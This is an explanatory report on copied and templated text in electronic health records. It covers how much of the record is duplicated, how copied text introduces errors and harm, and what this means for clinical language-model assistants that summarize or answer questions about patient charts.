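# How Clinical Language Model Assistants Read Cluttered and Copy-Forwarded Patient Records

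## What is in a patient record, and what does an assistant do with it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of one patient's care. It holds free-text notes, which clinicians write, and structured data, which are entries in fixed fields such as laboratory values, medication orders and diagnosis codes. American hospitals adopted EHRs quickly after a 2009 law set up payments for doing so. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019) report in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* that adoption among hospitals grew eightfold in six years. In *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) describes adoption as ubiquitous and ends its formal reporting on it.

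Hospitals have begun to connect language models to patient records. These assistants answer questions about a patient, summarize the record, or draft new text for it. The records are cluttered. About half of the text in hospital records duplicates earlier notes, and some of it is out of date or conflicts with other entries.

### The parts of the record

The notes from a hospital stay follow a fairly fixed order. The admission note comes first and covers why the patient came, past illnesses, current medicines, the physical examination and the first plan. The responsible team then writes a progress note every day, with overnight events, new results, an assessment of each problem and the plan for the next day. If the team consults a specialist, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist, that specialist writes a consultation note and often daily follow-up notes. Nurses, physiotherapists and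 pharmacists add their own notes. At the end, someone writes a discharge summary for whoever looks after the patient next. Its central part, the hospital course summary, describes what happened during the stay. Between stays, every clinic visit adds another note.

The structured side looks more like a set of tables. It holds dated laboratory results and a medication list, which gives each drug's dose, start date and status, such as "active" or "discontinued". When a doctor stops a drug, one click changes its status. A signed note, however, stays as it was apart from any addendum, so changing the medication list doesn't correct existing notes that mention the drug, or the next note if its author starts from an old one.

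### How text gets into a note

Clinicians type or dictate some of each note. The rest is added in other ways, including two kinds of copying that Corby (2025) distinguishes in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. Copy-paste puts a piece of an earlier note, perhaps a paragraph of history or a scan report, into a new one. Copy-forward brings over the entire earlier note, including its template and formatting, for the author to edit. A pasted sentence is in the new note because someone picked it, but a copied-forward sentence stays unless someone removes it, so the author has to find each one that is no longer true.

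Templated text is wording that the software inserts in the same form for many patients. A doctor types a short code (a "smart phrase" in Epic's software), and a full paragraph appears, such as a normal heart and lung examination. Automatic import pulls structured data into the note, such as the last three days of laboratory values or the current medication list. These data are current when imported but do not update afterwards, so a medication list that a doctor imported on 2 March will still be in that note in December, looking much like a current one.

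These methods also remove provenance: where a passage came from, who wrote it and when. Some clinicians Corby interviewed described colleagues copying from other people's notes without attributing or checking the content.

### Why clinicians copy

Clinicians copy text mostly to save time. Corby interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic health center in Oregon in 2023, and they described copying as the way to get through a day with too many patients and too many notes. One faculty member copied more on busier days. Another called the tools "a survival mechanism", while a third called them "sloppy and paste". The participants were volunteers from an earlier survey, and the institution was debating limits on copying at the time, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

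Billing and legal requirements also encourage long, copied notes. In the United States, a note has to justify the bill and satisfy regulators as well as inform the next doctor. Interviewees said they wrote more than care required because they feared liability and insurers refusing to pay. Colicchio and colleagues report that American notes are significantly longer than those in other developed countries, and that physicians may spend up to two hours on electronic documentation for each hour with patients. An obvious response is to start from yesterday's note, which already contains everything the payer wants.

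Clinicians also have good medical reasons to copy text. Copying a radiologist's report word for word avoids paraphrasing errors, and a carried-forward note keeps a long, complicated history in view of the whole team. Hospital teams and doctors who follow chronic illness for years therefore copy heavily, while emergency physicians, who mostly see new patients, tend not to. Software affects how much people copy too. A trainee who also worked in the Veterans Affairs system told Corby's team that copy-pasting was awkward there and copy-forward did not exist. Where copying is easy, notes usually grow longer without adding much new information, a problem called note bloat.

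### An invented patient

Margaret Doyle, an invented patient, is 76 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and can cause a stroke. For years she took apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers this risk. In March she came to the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The team stopped the apixaban, explained why in the discharge summary, and marked it "discontinued" in the medication list. Her cardiologist started her next clinic note by copying February's, which included the phrase "atrial fibrillation, on apixaban". Other clinicians then copied from the cardiologist's note. By November, eleven notes written after the bleed contained "on apixaban".

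Her record has three kinds of clutter. Redundant text repeats what the record already holds. All eleven notes mention her 2009 gallbladder operation, which is accurate but makes the record longer. Outdated text was true when written but no longer describes the patient. The phrase "on apixaban" was correct in February and became wrong on the day of the bleed. Contradictory text consists of entries that cannot all be true. Here, all eleven notes say she takes apixaban, but the medication list omits it. Some notes even contradict themselves, because they include an imported copy of the current medication list a few lines below the copied phrase.

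This sentence is redundant, outdated and contradictory, and each problem needs a different remedy. Deleting ten of the eleven copies would shorten the record but leave the false statement in it. Finding the contradiction does not show which entry is correct, because medication lists are sometimes wrong too. Mrs. Doyle might still be taking tablets from a bottle at home, or a doctor elsewhere might have restarted the drug. The March discharge summary, which records the bleed and the decision to stop the drug, is the best evidence that she should be off it.

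The eleven-to-one count is not evidence, because the eleven notes repeat a single observation from February. Only a record of where each note's text came from would show this. If Mrs. Doyle arrives with a stroke, whether she takes a blood thinner affects whether doctors can safely give her a clot-dissolving drug.

### What a language model does with all this

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to continue a text by predicting one token at a time. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once. A general-purpose model has no information about Mrs. Doyle except what the surrounding software puts in that window.

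Patient records can be too long for a language model to read at once. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford Medicine built into its own EHR. Only about 35% of its queries came to fewer than 120,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words, the length of a novel. More than half of the sessions also drew on records from other institutions. ChatEHR picks a model according to the size of the record and, if the record is still too large, splits it into chunks. Other assistants use retrieval, which means selecting the passages that seem relevant to a question and giving the model only those. An answer about Mrs. Doyle could then depend heavily on whether the selection includes the discharge summary from March.

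An assistant's output can contain claims that the record does not support, or it can omit relevant facts. Shah and colleagues divide unsupported claims into hallucinations, which appear nowhere in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. Their example of a hallucination is a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy might be a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. An omission, such as leaving the bleed out of a summary of Mrs. Doyle's year, could mislead a surgeon even if every sentence in the summary were true.

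These definitions assume that the record is consistent. If the summary includes "takes apixaban", and eleven notes support this but the medication list contradicts it, whether the statement counts as an error depends on which entries the grader checks.

All of these errors can also occur with a short, tidy record, because models misread numbers and mix up dates for reasons unrelated to copying. To show that clutter caused an error, a researcher needs some comparison, ideally the same record with and without the clutter. An error rate measured only on real notes combines errors caused by clutter with errors that have other causes.

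### What assistants do, and how many clinicians use them

Clinicians and hospitals use assistants in four main ways. Clinicians ask questions about the chart, such as whether the patient has had recent chemotherapy. They request summaries before a visit, at a shift change or when a patient is transferred. They also have assistants draft documents, including visit notes from a recording of the conversation, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. Hospitals use assistants for screening, in which software applies one fixed question to many records without anyone opening them.

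Stanford has examples of most of these. Summaries made up 30.3% of the queries that clinicians typed into ChatEHR, and specific questions about the chart, called record review, made up 27.6%. About three quarters of the sessions were a single question and answer. Seven automated processes run separately from the chat. They include searches for patients who may qualify for hospice care, for signs of infection after surgery, and for patients who could move to a less intensive unit. The last search saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day by hand.

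The best national source is a survey that the American Hospital Association ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed the answers of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text, in some form, and that 61% used it within the EHR. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% used it within the EHR in 2024, so this use roughly doubled in a year.

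A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the tool, so surveys of individual doctors give lower figures. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 28% used AI to summarize charts, up from 12% in 2024.

| Use | Hospitals, 2025: Richwine and colleagues | Physicians, early 2026: American Medical Association |
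|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (from recorded visits) | 28% (with billing codes and other charting) |
| Replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% (discharge summaries) | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% (nursing handoff), 26% (transfer between care settings) | 28% |

The categories do not match exactly, and the hospital questionnaire had no item for asking free-form questions about the chart. That use seems to be less common so far. Anderson, Beyer and Blauer (2026), in *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026*, compared clinicians' answers from 12 organizations that use Epic, the largest American EHR vendor. Documentation was the most common use of AI, followed by summaries of patient histories and then summaries of shifts or stays. Chart search was at an earlier stage. All 12 organizations had above-average satisfaction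 with their EHR, so they are probably ahead of the typical hospital.

More recent numbers come from the makers and are counts of customers and uses. When Epic released its note-drafting feature in February 2026, it said its chart summaries were used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as the previous November. In March, Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) reported that more than 85% of its customers used Epic AI, a figure that also covers features for billing and for patients. By August, over 300 healthcare organizations used the summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), which gives Epic's share of the acute-care market as 43.7%.

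Assistants that answer questions about patient charts are also spreading. In March 2026, Epic began a pilot at Tampa General Hospital that lets doctors ask questions about a patient's record aloud (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). In August, Abridge extended its chart-connected assistant across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*). OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic in September. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collects reactions from five health system leaders.

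## How much of the record is copied?

The estimate that about half the text in hospital records duplicates earlier notes comes mainly from one study. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed every note about adult patients at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, from 2015 to 2020. Nurses, therapists and front desk staff wrote many of the 104 million notes, which covered almost two million patients. Of the 33 billion words in these notes, 50.1% repeated earlier text about the same patient.

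Software slid a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time. It counted all ten words as duplicated if they had already appeared in the same order, either earlier in that note or in an earlier note about the same patient. Ten-word sequences seldom match by chance, so most matches come from copying or templates. The method misses reworded text, so Steinkamp and colleagues think 50.1% is probably an underestimate.

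About 54.1% of the duplicated text matched a note by the same author, and 45.9% matched a note by someone else. These shares are rough. The software matched each passage to the most recent earlier note that contained it, so if a resident copies a cardiologist's sentence on Monday and again on Tuesday, the Tuesday copy counts as copied from her own note. Two doctors who use the same template also look as if one had copied the other. Even so, a lot of old text reappears under a new name, and a reader can easily mistake it for a second clinician's independent finding.

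### Three ways to measure duplication

The Penn study measured text overlap, the share of a note that already appears in earlier notes. Other researchers use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Redundancy in Electronic Health Record Corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) describes an early example, in which Wrenn and colleagues aligned 1,670 inpatient notes line by line. Redundancy was 30% in admission notes, 54% in progress notes and 78% in sign-out notes, which a doctor leaves for the colleague taking over.

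Epic's software records how many characters of a note the author typed, how many the author copied from elsewhere, and how many came from templates or automatic import. These logs make it possible to measure copying without comparing texts.

Suppose Mrs. Doyle is back in the hospital, and on Monday her resident writes: "Mrs. Doyle slept well and has no chest pain. Heart rate 88 on metoprolol. Continue current dose and check potassium tomorrow. Home on Friday." Tuesday's note is identical except that "well" becomes "badly", "88" becomes "94" and "tomorrow" becomes "today". Only three of the 24 words differ, so the notes are 87.5% similar by edit distance. But the longest unchanged stretch is eight words, so a text overlap measure that looks for matching ten-word stretches would count Tuesday's note as 0% duplicated. The log would show mostly copied text if the resident copied Monday's note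 forward and changed three words, and no copied text if she retyped it.

The ten-word window can also give a higher figure for copying than edit distance does. If a note consists of two twelve-word sentences that share no words, and the next day's note has the same sentences in reverse order, the window marks every word as duplicated. Turning one note into the other takes 24 edits, as many as there are words, so by edit distance the two notes are 0% similar.

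Real notes are longer and contain long unchanged passages, so the methods usually disagree by less than this. The result still depends heavily on researchers' other choices, such as the minimum length of a match. *Detecting Clinically Relevant New Information in Clinical Notes Across Specialties and Settings* cites a study of 167,076 Veterans Affairs progress notes that counted only matches of at least 40 consecutive words and found copied text in just 9% of notes. Reviewers who read 1,891 Veterans Affairs notes in Salt Lake City by hand found copied text in about 20%.

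Both Veterans Affairs figures are shares of notes, so they can't be compared directly with Penn's share of words. *A Practical Approach for Monitoring the Use of Copy-Paste in Clinical Notes* (Vawdrey, Cauthorn and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of figure for about 2.3 million inpatient notes. Copy-paste was used in 42% of the notes, but only 19% of the content was copied, according to *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which cites the study.

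The measured share of copied text also depends on which earlier notes the software searches. *CARE* (2026), a paper on catching omissions in medical summaries, searched only earlier text from the same hospital stay. It counted two sentences as repeats if the words they shared made up at least 80% of all the distinct words in the pair. Across 500 stays, 19.9% of sentences repeated earlier ones, compared with 16.5% when only exact repeats counted and 23.9% when the threshold was 60%. This kind of search misses text that a doctor copies from previous years' notes. If an admission note included Mrs. Doyle's 2009 gallbladder operation, the first mention would count as new, even though all eleven notes from before the stay included it.

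The most thorough recent count, in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), combines text matching with logs of the notes and templates each author drew on. Software that strips repeated text flagged 47.3% of characters as templated or repeat copies in the full histories of 1,000 Stanford patients, which contained 435,797 notes. Raising the minimum passage length from 25 to 75 characters lowered this figure only from 49.0% to 45.1%. Of the flagged text, 45% was found only through the logs and 22% only through text matching. The logs don't cover notes written before logging began or text copied from another institution. They also don't mark which words came from each source, so the software has to work that out by comparing the texts.

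### Copied text and templated text

Studies based on logs show that authors type little of the text in their notes. Wang and colleagues examined 23,630 progress notes by students, residents and hospital physicians on the general medicine service at the University of California, San Francisco. Their conference abstract, *How Original: Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, reports that 18% of the text was typed, 50% copied and 33% imported. The figures they published in 2017, which Cahoon and colleagues cite, are 18%, 46% and 36%.

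Two later studies used logs from Oregon Health & Science University. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covers clinic visits. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) covers 60,127 daily notes from the medical intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022, and separates notes by residents (doctors in training) from notes by attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for the patients).

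| Progress notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, inpatient: Wang and colleagues | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Outpatient clinics, 2018: Rule and colleagues | 29.4% | 14.7% | 55.9% |
| Intensive care, residents: Grattan and colleagues | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, attendings: Grattan and colleagues | 26% | 17% | 57% |

Copying is the largest source of text in the inpatient notes that trainees write, while templates are the largest source in clinic notes. Rule and colleagues also compared the texts themselves, and the two results look contradictory at first. In 2018 the median clinic note shared 58.8% of its words, in the same order, with the author's last note on that patient. Yet only 14.7% of clinic text was copied. Templates probably account for most of the difference, because a doctor who inserts the same smart phrase at every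 visit produces matching notes without copying anything. (The comparison covered only return visits with the same author, so the two figures describe somewhat different sets of notes.)

Duplicated text can come from templates as well as copying, so a record that is half duplicated is not necessarily half copied. The difference also matters for accuracy, because a copied sentence was usually true of the patient at some point, while a templated one may describe something nobody checked.

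### Whether the share is growing

Clinic notes at a university in Oregon became longer and more repetitive between 2009 and 2018. Rule and colleagues studied 2.7 million notes from 46 specialties, covering 200,000 randomly chosen patients with at least two primary care visits. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words to 642. Among the roughly one million notes that had a suitable earlier note for comparison, median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Clinicians who had joined the university more recently wrote longer notes, by 1.8% for each later year of joining, after adjusting for the year of the visit. This suggests that the growth comes partly from how new clinicians learn to write notes, and would continue even if established doctors never changed their habits.

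The rise at Penn looks much steeper, from 33.0% duplicated text in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of it may come from the method. The collection began in January 2015, so the software could compare a 2015 note with at most twelve months of earlier text, but a 2020 note with up to six years. The Oregon clinic figures avoid this problem because Rule and colleagues compared each note only with the one before it. Penn's hospitals also moved to Epic partway through the study, which may have affected the increase there.

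In the Oregon intensive care unit, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. The median resident note lengthened by 21%, to about 11,000 characters. The copied share of attendings' notes did not change. Heavy workloads explain little of the increase in residents' copying. On days when residents had more notes to write than usual, the templated share rose somewhat (a correlation of 0.23), but the copied share hardly changed (0.07). That fits poorly with the Oregon clinicians' account to Corby that busy days lead to more copying. Perhaps residents now copy so much on ordinary days that busy ones add little.

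Outpatient notes may have become shorter since Rule's data end, because Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, reduced its documentation requirements for clinic visits in 2019 and again in 2021. All of the large counts come from American health systems, and two come from the same university. American notes are unusually long, so these percentages may be too high for hospitals elsewhere.

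### Where copying concentrates

Copying is heaviest in notes that must be complete and that clinicians rewrite every day. At Penn, most of the text in physicians' progress notes and nurses' care plans was duplicated. Notes about single events, such as an operation or a phone call, contained much less duplicated text. At Stanford, 37% of the text in progress notes was copied, compared with 22% in both discharge summaries and admission notes. Templates supplied about 60% of the text in patients' take-home instructions.

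A note with little duplication may still contain little new information. The average telephone note at Penn had only 42 new words, compared with 798 in the average inpatient admission note. Physicians' notes had the most new information of any group's, although 30% to 70% of their text was old. Software that skipped the most repetitive notes would therefore skip many of the most informative ones.

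Long charts contain a larger share of duplicated text than short ones. At Penn, the share rose with the number of notes in a record and levelled off near 60%. At Stanford, the software flagged 47.3% of all text but 38.9% of the average patient's chart, because long charts contain more repetition and make up more of the total. The median record at Penn had 4,285 words, but the mean was 16,826 because a small number of patients have very long records. Doctors have the most reason to ask an assistant to summarize these records, which also contain the most repeated text.

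Redundancy also varies by specialty, though in Oregon the median note was more than half redundant in 38 of the 46 specialties Rule and colleagues studied. Over the decade, redundancy rose most in surgical clinics, by 16.6 percentage points, and least in primary care, by 6.5. Corby's interviewees said that clinicians in specialties with structured, templated notes copied less than those who have to write out detailed reasoning.

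Emergency department notes are at the low end for copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments in Virginia's Inova system from May 2024 to June 2025. Of the conventionally written notes, 18.3% contained any copied content, compared with 9.4% of notes that an AI tool had drafted from a recording of the visit. Clinicians chose when to use the tool and did so for 8.6% of notes, so some of the difference may come from the kind of visit they chose it for.

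Hospital trainees copy more than senior doctors, probably in part because attendings in teaching hospitals often add a short note of their own to the resident's full one. In the Oregon intensive care unit, the median attending note was less than a fifth as long as the median resident note. In clinics, though, residents and fellows wrote notes that were 26% longer than other clinicians' but 7 percentage points less redundant.

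In a progress note, laboratory results, vital signs and medication lists change most reliably from day to day because templates import fresh values each morning. The assessment and plan also gets new text every day, but it is usually added to the old text. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, compared 4,938 notes from two Seattle hospitals with the previous day's note on the same patient and found a median similarity of 66%. The average note had 886 words, about 500 of them in the assessment and plan. Note writers often copied that section from the day before and added to it, so in some notes it passed 2,000 words. A reader looking for today's decision has to find it among decisions from earlier in the week.

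Doctors copy the history and physical examination as well, but don't add to them, so these sections stay short and their repetition is harder to notice. Yet these sections should describe the patient that day. In *Assessing the Quality of Electronic Medical Records*, a review of residents' notes, duplication often occurred in the "subjective" section, which covers what the patient reports. Grattan and colleagues closely read 173 of the intensive care notes from 2022 and found at least one error in copied text in 86% of them. The physical examination included copied text in 76% of these notes, and in 10% it was entirely another author's words.

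## Does copying introduce errors and harm patients?

Copying clearly puts errors into notes, but it is much harder to show that those errors injure patients. The evidence of injury consists of case reports, a handful of missed diagnoses and a small share of malpractice claims, and in most of these cases copying was only one of several things that went wrong.

### How a copied sentence becomes false

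Most copied sentences are true when first written, as "on apixaban" was in Mrs. Doyle's February clinic note. A copied sentence becomes false if the patient's situation changes, and each note that repeats it gives it a newer date. In Corby's interviews, clinicians admitted they sometimes forget to update copied text, especially in hectic settings.

A copied record of a 2009 operation stays accurate, but a copied physical examination can be wrong by the next morning. *Copy/Paste* (2015), a review of 51 articles conducted by the patient safety nonprofit ECRI Institute, cites a study of Veterans Affairs charts in which clinicians copied examinations an average of 128 days after the original. The review also describes a doctor who read that a comatose patient was on "postoperative day two" and told the family that the surgery was recent. Colleagues had copied the phrase every day for five and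 a half weeks, and the family never regained its trust in the doctor.

An error is harder to spot once other authors have copied it. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", the usual abbreviation for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor ordered a CT scan to look for a new clot, but the patient said he had never had a clot or taken blood thinners. The doctor searched older notes and found the first "PE" nearly ten years earlier, where it stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted it under past medical history, and later authors carried it forward until it also reached the problem list. The patient was not harmed, and the doctor corrected the record.

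Hirschtick was not sure the correction would last, since "PE was confirmed numerous times in the EMR and debunked only once." Steinkamp and colleagues write more generally that copies of an error spread until nobody can correct them all, and that the software has no way to mark a statement as wrong.

The "PE" entry was never true, so copying created the error. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a case report on the US government's patient safety site, describes a similar error in the record of a man whose history included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. The report traces this history to his wife, who often came to his appointments. Somebody had pasted her history into his record, where it stayed for several years. A hysterectomy in a man's chart is easy to notice, but a wrong penicillin allergy would not be.

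### Errors in intensive care notes

The most detailed recent count of errors in copied text comes from the Oregon intensive care unit. Grattan and colleagues sampled 180 residents' notes from 2022, 15 from each month, and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. One reviewer read only the copied text in each note and compared it with other entries from the 24 hours before the resident finished the note, including drug administration records, radiology reports, signed orders and consultants' recommendations.

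The study counted three kinds of error:

- In an error of omission, something had happened but the note left it out. One patient was receiving the antibiotic ampicillin, for example, and the plan did not mention it.
- In an error of commission, the note described a different action from the real one. One note included "holding quetiapine" while the patient was still getting the drug.
- In a temporal error, a copied statement no longer described the patient. One note had the team stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after the patient had worsened and the team had restarted it.

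The reviewer found 521 errors, or about three per note. Of these, 320 were omissions, 143 were errors of commission and 58 were temporal errors. The assessment and plan contained 450 of the 521 errors, including 86 in a daily safety checklist that covers basics such as feeding and clot prevention. An assistant that summarized such a note accurately could still misdescribe the patient.

Copying may not have caused all 521 errors. The reviewer checked only copied text, so there is no comparable error rate for typed text. A resident who forgets to add a new antibiotic to a copied plan might also forget it in a typed one. The correlations also suggest that copying did not cause every error. Errors of omission and commission were unrelated to the copied share of the note, although notes with a larger copied share had more temporal errors (a correlation of 0.22). Temporal errors also became slightly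 more common later in the stay (0.15), and the total number of errors was unrelated to the length of the note.

The 58 temporal errors are therefore the most plausible results of copying, and they affected at most a third of the notes. That count may be too low because the categories overlap. For example, a resident copied "No new imaging" from a two-day-old note, although the patient had had two scans in the past day. Grattan and colleagues counted this as an error of commission, but the statement may well have been true when it was first written.

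Other features of the method could have made the total too high or too low. Because the typed text was masked, the reviewer could have counted something as missing that the resident had typed elsewhere in the note. Some orders may also have come just after the resident signed. But the reviewer could not check the symptoms that patients reported, which could have lowered the total.

Grattan and colleagues did not study whether any of the errors affected care, and many may not have. ECRI Institute summarizes an older review of Veterans Affairs records in which raters judged only about 2.4% of copying events to be misleading and to pose some risk to the patient. But one record can contain many copied passages, and Hirschtick reports from the same research that 10% of patients' records contained a copying error with a high risk of harm, fraud or a lawsuit.

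### From errors to injuries

The counts of duplicated text from Penn, Stanford and the Oregon clinics show that copying is common, but they don't measure whether it hurt anyone. ECRI Institute searched the literature from 2010 to early 2015 and found three case reports, but no study of how often copying leads to an adverse outcome.

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes one such case. A hospital admitted a 77-year-old woman with diarrhea and dehydration after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. She had once had a pulmonary embolism, so the intern's admission note included a plan for heparin injections to prevent another, but nobody ordered them. The next day she moved to a different team, whose intern copied the plan into a new note. The team copied that note on four consecutive days, and a resident and an attending co-signed it. Two days after going home she became short of breath, and doctors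 found a clot in her lung. Only then did anyone check the medication record and see that she had never received heparin.

The other two reports are similar. In one, a primary care doctor failed to diagnose a man's heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan over 12 visits in two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor lost a lawsuit. In the other, a clinician writing the first note about a feverish infant ruled out contact with tuberculosis, although the family had recently traveled to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied that statement for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child had serious lasting deficits.

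In all three cases, a clinician made the original mistake without copying, and copying then made it look settled. Hersh points out that a written plan can also fail to become an order in paper records.

In a more recent case on PSNet, by contrast, the copied sentence went out of date as the patient got worse. A 38-year-old man came to the hospital after a motorcycle crash. A spinal scan on day 6 showed a small amount of blood or fluid around the cord in his neck but no pressure on the cord, and the progress notes did not mention the finding. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examinations, filled in from earlier notes, with the phrase "moves all extremities". A nurse recorded that he pulled his legs away from a stimulus on day 7 but not on day 8. On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team was aware. The team did not repeat the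 scan until day 13, when it showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the neck.

The copied examination may have delayed the diagnosis, since anyone who read only the doctors' notes would have thought his legs were working. Doctors often skip nurses' notes, and the commentary on the case cites a study in which attendings and residents viewed fewer than 20% of them. But the team may not have examined him at all, or the nurse may have told the wrong team. In either case, the diagnosis could have come just as late even if the doctors had copied nothing.

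Case reports cannot show how often this happens. The best attempt to measure it is *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013). Software searched 212,165 primary care visits from 2006 and 2007 at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system, and flagged those followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or another visit. Physicians read a sample of the flagged records and a control group of unflagged ones, and found 190 missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses. In 14 of these cases (7.4%), the clinician had copied earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all the diagnostic errors.

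The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says copying led to 2.6% of the errors, a stronger claim than the original finding that copying contributed to them. One reviewer made most of these judgments, and when a second reviewer checked 10% of the records, the two agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong. Singh and colleagues did not report how often clinicians copied notes at visits without an error. If the rate was about 7% there too, copied notes were no more likely than others to accompany a wrong diagnosis. Singh and colleagues rated most of the 190 errors as capable of moderate to severe harm, but did not separately rate the five linked to copying or record what happened to those patients. The data are nearly 20 years old, from a time when clinicians probably copied much less.

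### Malpractice claims and statistical links

Malpractice claims involve actual injuries. CRICO, which insures the Harvard-affiliated hospitals, runs a national database of claims in which nurses code the causes. In an early analysis of 147 cases to which the EHR contributed, copied or pre-filled text played a part in 10% (Ruder, 2014, *Malpractice Claims Analysis Confirms Risks in EHRs*). For cases closed between 2017 and 2021, CRICO attributes about 1% to EHR problems and finds copied or pre-filled text in about a third of those, or roughly three claims in a thousand. Cases with copied text were more likely than others to end in a payment, but the average payment was about the same, around $450,000.

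One of the injuries is similar to Mrs. Doyle's situation. CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* describes a patient who developed toxicity from amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug. A clinician had copied the history and medication list from an earlier note that did not include the drug, so the new note did not show that the patient was already taking it.

Other claims data also suggest that copying is a small part of the problem. Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, reviewed 122 outpatient claims in which the EHR may have contributed to a wrong or late diagnosis. Only eight involved documentation errors of any kind, while 112 involved the testing stage, such as ordering a test or interpreting its result. But claims undercount copying, because most injured patients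 never sue and the reviewers worked from claim summaries, which may not mention copying.

Grattan and colleagues cite research as linking heavy duplication to hospital-acquired infections and to readmissions. The research on hospital-acquired conditions covered 7,844 notes about 50 patients, all of whom had such a condition. With no comparison group, it shows only that copying was common. The readmissions research used inpatient records from 2016 to 2018, when a new policy restricted copying. Readmissions within 14 days for the same disease tracked the amount of copied text, with a lag of one month. This is the closest thing to a test of whether less copying means less harm. But the two could have moved together for other reasons, and copying fell, rose and fell again after the policy began.

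A study of 5,914 people with diabetes, summarized by ECRI Institute, shows how copying can accompany worse outcomes without causing them. Patients reached their blood sugar target sooner when doctors recorded advice on diet, exercise or weight more often and in fresh wording. Advice recorded in copied sentences had no more effect than no recorded advice. Some of the copied sentences probably described conversations that never took place, so retyping them would not have helped the patients.

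### What a ban on copying would cost

Less copying could spread a patient's history across more notes. Steinkamp and colleagues compared the duplication in each type of note at Penn with its "scatter", the number of notes a clinician would have to open to read 500 new words. That number was about 12 for telephone notes and less than one for admission notes. Most types of note had either high duplication or high scatter. Progress notes and nursing assessments repeat a great deal but keep most of the relevant information in one place. Operative notes were low on both measures, because a surgeon describes at length a single event that needs no daily updates.

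Steinkamp and colleagues conclude that a simple ban on copying would make information harder to find. Their data support this only indirectly, because they compared different types of note rather than the same notes before and after a ban. A telephone note, for example, would be short even if copying were allowed. New words are also a crude measure of useful information. Singh and colleagues' results provide some support for the conclusion, since failure to review earlier documentation contributed to 15.3% of the diagnostic errors, about six times the share for copying mistakes. If clinicians already overlook what is in older notes, keeping a patient's history out of the newest one could cause more missed diagnoses than it prevents.

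ECRI Institute cites a survey of 315 physicians in which 71% thought copying made notes more likely to contain outdated information, but 79% thought it improved the record of the hospital course and 82% wanted copying to continue. Only 3% reported making an error because a copied note confused them, though physicians may not notice or admit such errors.

Hersh suggests letting doctors copy verified history, such as a past operation, but not findings likely to change, such as a physical examination. That rule would have prevented the six identical examinations of the motorcyclist. It might not have helped Mrs. Doyle, because a drug she had taken for years could easily be mistaken for settled history.

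Steinkamp and colleagues would rather change the software so that clinicians edit one shared document and the system keeps every earlier version. Mrs. Doyle's record would then have one current sentence about apixaban, though someone would still have to remember to update it.

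## How do assistants search a long record, and what do they miss?

When a record is too long for a language model to read at once, the software has to split it or select parts of it, and copied text can interfere with both.

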